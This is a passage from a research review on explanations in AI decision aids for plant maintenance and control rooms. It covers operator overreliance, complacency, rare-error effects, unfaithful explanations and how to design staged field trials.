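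Suppose an engineer working with the cooler believes that clogged fins always reduce the flow, and the aid reports reduced performance based on the temperature alone. The engineer might focus on disputing the temperature and overlook a pressure reading that supports the aid. A contrastive explanation could make this more likely, because it shows only the few features that separate two states. But a contrastive explanation could also help if it showed that flow is often normal in coolers with clogged fins. Wan and colleagues did not test either possibility.

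### Counterfactuals in drone security and maintenance

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) included counterfactual explanations in a task taken from security work. Its 57 participants checked alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. All had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper does not report that any of them operated drones.

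One group saw the software's verdict without an explanation. A second group had a dashboard with four tools:

- graphs of how each feature generally affected the probability of an attack
- the contribution of each feature to the present verdict
- a counterfactual showing the smallest change that would have altered the verdict
- a tool for changing the readings to see how the verdict responded

The third group could ask questions of a language model, which answered in prose using the same four tools. Nguyen and colleagues treated the counterfactuals as evidence for diagnosis, not as instructions, which avoids confusing a different reading with a repair.

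Everyone judged the same 20 alerts before and after using their display. The software was right about 14 of them. Some of its mistakes came with high confidence, so participants could not simply trust the confident verdicts.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switching to correct advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
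| Resisting wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of display improved accuracy, but accepting every verdict would have given 70% accuracy. The conversational display group did about that well, and the dashboard group only slightly better. With either display, people were much less likely to resist wrong advice.

The test statistics printed for the agreement rate, RAIR and RSR look doubtful because they are much larger than the averages and standard deviations would suggest for 57 people. A rough recalculation still supports a difference between the groups in RSR (p ≈ .005), but not in RAIR (p ≈ .5). RSR differs by only about 1.5 standard errors between the dashboard and the conversation, so the experiment does not establish that conversation causes more overreliance than a dashboard. There is stronger evidence that explanations of either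 kind reduced resistance to wrong advice.

Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 vs. 3.90), and trust was almost the same (4.23 vs. 4.20). These ratings revealed little about how readily people in either group abandoned correct answers. Both displays contained counterfactuals along with three other tools, so the experiment cannot show whether the counterfactuals helped, did harm or went unused.

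A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave contrastive or counterfactual explanations to working maintenance engineers or control-room staff. The task in the Toronto experiments comes closest to such work, but the plant was simulated. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues mentioned a new project by Gentile with the telecommunications company Ericsson on transparency in condition-based maintenance in industrial settings. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a move to small simulator studies that test operators individually on automation failures, with the aim of finding ways to help them handle such failures. The presentation gives no results.

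The Siemens experiment is a practical model for filling this gap because it randomly assigned one shift's workers to two displays and took 35 minutes per person. A maintenance version could use recorded sensor readings from machines that inspectors later opened, so the researchers would know each machine's true condition. It would need to give each engineer more than five wrong pieces of advice to measure whether adding a contrast or counterfactual helped them catch the errors.

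## Whether laboratory results carry over to plants

Most of the evidence on normative, contrastive and counterfactual explanations comes from laboratories and online experiments. A plant manager who wants to apply it has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The people in the experiment resemble the plant's operators.
2. The experimental task resembles the operators' work.
3. The aid in the experiment makes the same kinds of error as the plant's aid, and about as often.
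4. Participants and operators have similar incentives.
5. The explanations describe the aid equally well in both places.
6. Therefore, an explanation that improved decisions in the experiment will improve them in the plant.

The laboratory and the plant need to be alike only in ways that affect what an explanation does. Engineers may diagnose a cooler better than students whatever the display, but the students' results still carry over if the explanation helps both groups by the same amount, though not if it tells the engineers only what they already know.

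### People, tasks and incentives

In the 2021 Toronto experiment, Rajabiyazdi and colleagues trained students in a fixed procedure, partly to reduce the influence of their prior knowledge. This made the participants comparable but removed the knowledge that an engineer would use to judge an explanation. Online experiments can be further from plant work. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants, who were not assumed to have any experience, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and received scripted advice about landing a probe.

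An engineer may also gain less than a student from the same aid. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts who used AI decision support in controlled experiments. The results suggest that a person and an AI system together outperform either alone only when both perform at similarly high levels.

Expertise offers less protection against inattention. Researchers call it "complacency" when operators monitor an automated system too little and miss its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that observed complacency in experts as well as novices.

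Inattention matters more in a plant than in most experiments, which usually present one estimate at a time and ask for a decision. An operator on shift may be dealing with an alarm or a phone call when the cooler's report arrives. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants detected fewer of the automation's failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. An explanation can help an operator catch a wrong "normal" report from the cooler's aid only if the operator reads it.

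Short experiments also cannot show what happens once an aid becomes familiar. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also declined as they gained experience with the system. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports that 40 people in a flight simulation were worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high. Operators who use an explanation carefully in the first week may ignore it after six months without a visible error.

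Incentives differ too. The Toronto students earned $15 an hour and entered a draw for another $25, and neither payment is described as depending on accuracy. In a plant, a wrong decision can damage a machine or injure someone, which may encourage careful checking, as larger rewards did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But operators may also be blamed more for wrongly overriding the aid than for wrongly following it, which would encourage them to accept its advice whatever the explanation shows.

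### Planted errors and real faults

The Toronto researchers put their errors in the aid's features and weights, so the sensor readings stayed usable and participants could check the aid against the graphs. A drifting thermometer would make both the graph and the advice wrong.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) examined a similar problem in simulated air traffic control. One form of automation highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and another gave more advanced help. The results suggest that providing both could help when only the more advanced form fails, but could be harmful when the highlighting fails too, because participants relied on it to direct their attention.

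Drift also produces runs of errors. Ten wrong reports out of 1,000 may all come from one thermometer in one week. An operator who accepts the first will probably accept the second, which looks almost the same, so a 60% chance of catching each error does not mean the operator will catch six of the ten. But a run also gives the operator a trend to notice, unlike the independent cases in the Toronto experiment.

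The type of error can affect trust as well. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) had participants rate an AI system that looked for people in sequences of images. Ratings averaged about 95 when its detection was perfect and about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Ratings also depended on how many images in a sequence the error affected. A trust score from an experiment with one kind of error may therefore not apply to an aid that makes a different kind.

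### When errors are rare

An aid that is wrong one time in six gives researchers enough errors to study, but a plant would probably not keep using it. Suppose operators catch 60% of wrong estimates (H = 0.60) and reject 10% of correct ones (F = 0.10). The table shows what happens to 1,000 estimates. All the rates are invented, and the last row allows for a change in the operators' behaviour.

| Share of estimates that are wrong | H | F | Wrong estimates caught | Correct estimates rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
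|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 of 167 | 83 of 833 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 6% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 13% |

In the first two rows, d′ is the same, at about 1.53. But when only 1% of estimates are wrong, operators make 99 needless rejections for every six errors they catch, so about 16 of every 17 rejections are mistakes. They do better than accepting everything only if a missed error is more than 16.5 times as serious as a needless rejection. When one estimate in six is wrong, that threshold is 0.83 times. For half of the rejections to be right at the 1% error rate, with H still at 0.60, F would have to fall to about 0.006, which would require a d′ of about 2.8.

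H and F would change, however, because an operator who knows that errors are rare has good reason to demand stronger evidence before rejecting advice. If both mistakes are equally serious and d′ is 1.53, an operator using the best cutoff would catch 39% of wrong estimates when one in six is wrong, but only about 1% when one in a hundred is.

Checking is also less worthwhile when errors are rare. In the earlier invented example, a check with normative and contrastive explanations took 25 seconds and caught 60% of wrong advice. If one estimate in six is wrong, that check is worthwhile when catching an error saves more than about four minutes, but the threshold rises to about 70 minutes if only one in a hundred is wrong.

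Real operators may not adjust this far. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants.

The best evidence on rare events comes from visual search, where people look for a target among other items. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "no target" (g = −1.80, a shift of almost two standard deviations). Their sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. If operators respond to rare wrong advice in the same way, both H and F will fall, as in the last row of the table. A larger share of their rejections will be right, but they will catch half as many errors.

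The shift may be smaller in a plant than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and operators seldom find out so quickly. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so the average across studies may be too high.

Asking colleagues for a second opinion may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote reduces errors only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

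### Explanations that misdescribe the aid

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the aid reached its answer. In the 2021 Toronto experiment, the displayed weights were faithful because the researchers used the same weights to calculate the aid's estimate. A plant's software has to derive its explanations from a model that may contain thousands of decision trees, and those explanations can be wrong.

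*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) distinguishes unfaithful explanations, such as one that cites every available feature when most had no effect, from unstable ones, which can differ even when the data and the model are the same. Srivastava and colleagues note a related weakness in SHAP and LIME, another common method, whose explanations can change dramatically after a small change in the input. For the cooler, a rise of 0.1 °C might change the stated reason from temperature to flow while the advice stays the same. An operator could mistake the new reason for a change in the machine.

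Counterfactuals can fail by changing the input too much or too little. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports both failures in language models asked to explain their own predictions. The models' counterfactuals usually changed the prediction but altered the input far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed the input too little to alter the prediction.

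The hypothetical cooler's aid switches to "normal" at 47 °C. If a language model wrote the explanation, it might write that the aid would have reported "normal" at 30 °C, which is true but doesn't show how close the reading was to the boundary. It might instead give 54 °C, which would be false. Software can detect the false statement by running the altered reading through the classifier.

Unfaithful explanations can affect decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes earlier research in which incorrect explanations made people's classifications less accurate, especially those of non-experts. In a task about architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also made people perform worse when they later worked alone. These studies measured accuracy rather than understanding of the model, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the advice without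 changing what they understood. Some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical ones could reduce it.

### What a laboratory can still establish

None of the five premises holds fully for the experiments on hydraulic maintenance, but their results are still relevant to plants. In a laboratory, researchers can vary only the explanation, and they know which estimates are wrong. If a plant introduces explanations and its operators then catch more errors, the cause could be the new display, recent training or an unusually obvious fault.

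A mechanism may also carry over to plants even if the size of its effect does not. Suppose an experiment shows that a contrastive explanation helps people by directing them to the instrument the aid's answer depends on, such as a thermometer. The explanation could help plant operators for the same reason if they have a second thermometer and time to read it. The size of the benefit would depend on how often thermometers fail. To show that the explanation works this way, the experiment would have to record which instruments people checked, because accuracy could also improve for other reasons.

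If rare errors change people's criterion but not their sensitivity, as the results on visual search suggest, an improvement in d′ is more likely to carry over to a plant than an improvement in the number of wrong estimates caught. A higher d′ would still be of little use to operators who had stopped reading the explanations.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, who had to simplify their own model, suggest that complex machine-learning models may not suit the controlled experiments traditional in human factors research. If so, an experiment controlled tightly enough to give trustworthy results may leave out the complexity that makes explanations necessary.

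### Laboratory findings in full-scale simulators

Human factors researchers have tested whether some older findings about automation apply to professionals. The best-known dispute is about the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that as automation takes over more of a task, people perform better while it works but worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supported this trade-off.

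Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of those experiments included anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In another, with air traffic controllers, more automation had no consistent effect on any measure. In a third, with airline pilots, more automation was associated with better routine performance.

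Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews followed operating procedures with different amounts of automated help. More automation increased their awareness of the situation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

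Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. The awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings did fit the prediction. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

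The objection about the valve matters for maintenance aids because a faulty thermometer is part of the plant but also supplies the aid's data. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) warns that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain. It describes three aviation events that challenge the narrow definition.

Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and report that their results support some laboratory findings. Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments on transparent displays had mixed results.

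Laboratory findings about such displays are not always consistent. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a leading model of what a transparent system should disclose, which US military researchers had developed. Performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and the effects on workload were mostly weak. The tests also applied the model in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. A plant manager should therefore look for a result that several laboratories have repeated before asking whether it applies to the plant.

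### Testing explanations in stages

A plant could test explanations first in a simulator, then on live data without showing anyone the results, and finally in normal work. The sample sizes below are rough calculations for a hypothetical plant.

| Stage | Main outcomes | Approximate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the plant's engineers | d′, decision time, workload, instruments checked | 29 engineers per display |
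| Silent trial on plant data | Error rate, causes of errors, faithfulness of explanations | 1,500 inspected cases |
| Randomised use | Wrong advice caught, correct advice rejected, late repairs, needless stops | 28,500 estimates per display |

The simulator stage would compare the present display with one that adds explanations. Nuclear plants already have a similar practice, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) calls "integrated system validation". It uses performance-based tests to evaluate a control room's design as a whole. For the cooler, the simulation should include interruptions and recordings of real sensor faults.

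Suppose engineers now catch 60% of wrong estimates, and the plant wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 75%. If every decision were independent, the plant would need about 150 wrong estimates per display. But decisions by the same engineer tend to be similar. With ten wrong estimates per engineer and a correlation of 0.1 between that engineer's decisions, the plant would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or 285 wrong estimates and about 29 engineers per display. A plant with fewer engineers could show each of them both displays, or run the experiment jointly with other plants.

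In the silent trial, the aid would analyse live readings, but nobody would see its advice. Inspectors would establish the true condition of the machines, including a random sample of those the aid classified as normal. If the aid is wrong about 1% of the time, inspecting 1,500 cases would measure that rate to within about half a percentage point. The cases must be separate, because a thousand readings from one cooler in one week reveal little about other coolers. The trial would also show what causes the aid's errors. If most came from drifting sensors and the simulator tests had covered only faulty weights, the engineers would need to return to the simulator.

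The last stage would assign displays at random to teams or weeks, since engineers on the same shift are likely to discuss what they see. If 1% of estimates are wrong, it takes 28,500 estimates per display to collect 285 wrong ones. With two displays and 200 reports a day, the trial would last more than nine months, and longer if decisions within a team are closely related.

The plant could shorten the trial by inserting old cases in which the advice is known to have been wrong. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and telling screeners immediately when they have found one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for the letter T. Inserting extra targets helped the students find more of the real ones, which appeared in 10% of trials. Later experiments suggested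 that the method works by making targets seem more common, and that it helps only with targets similar to the inserted ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what double screening achieved.

If a plant uses inserted cases, both groups should receive them, and the software should identify each one as inserted as soon as the engineer has decided, so that nobody stops a healthy machine. The plant would also have to keep inserting cases after the trial. Otherwise engineers might become less watchful, and the trial's results would overstate how many errors they catch in normal work.
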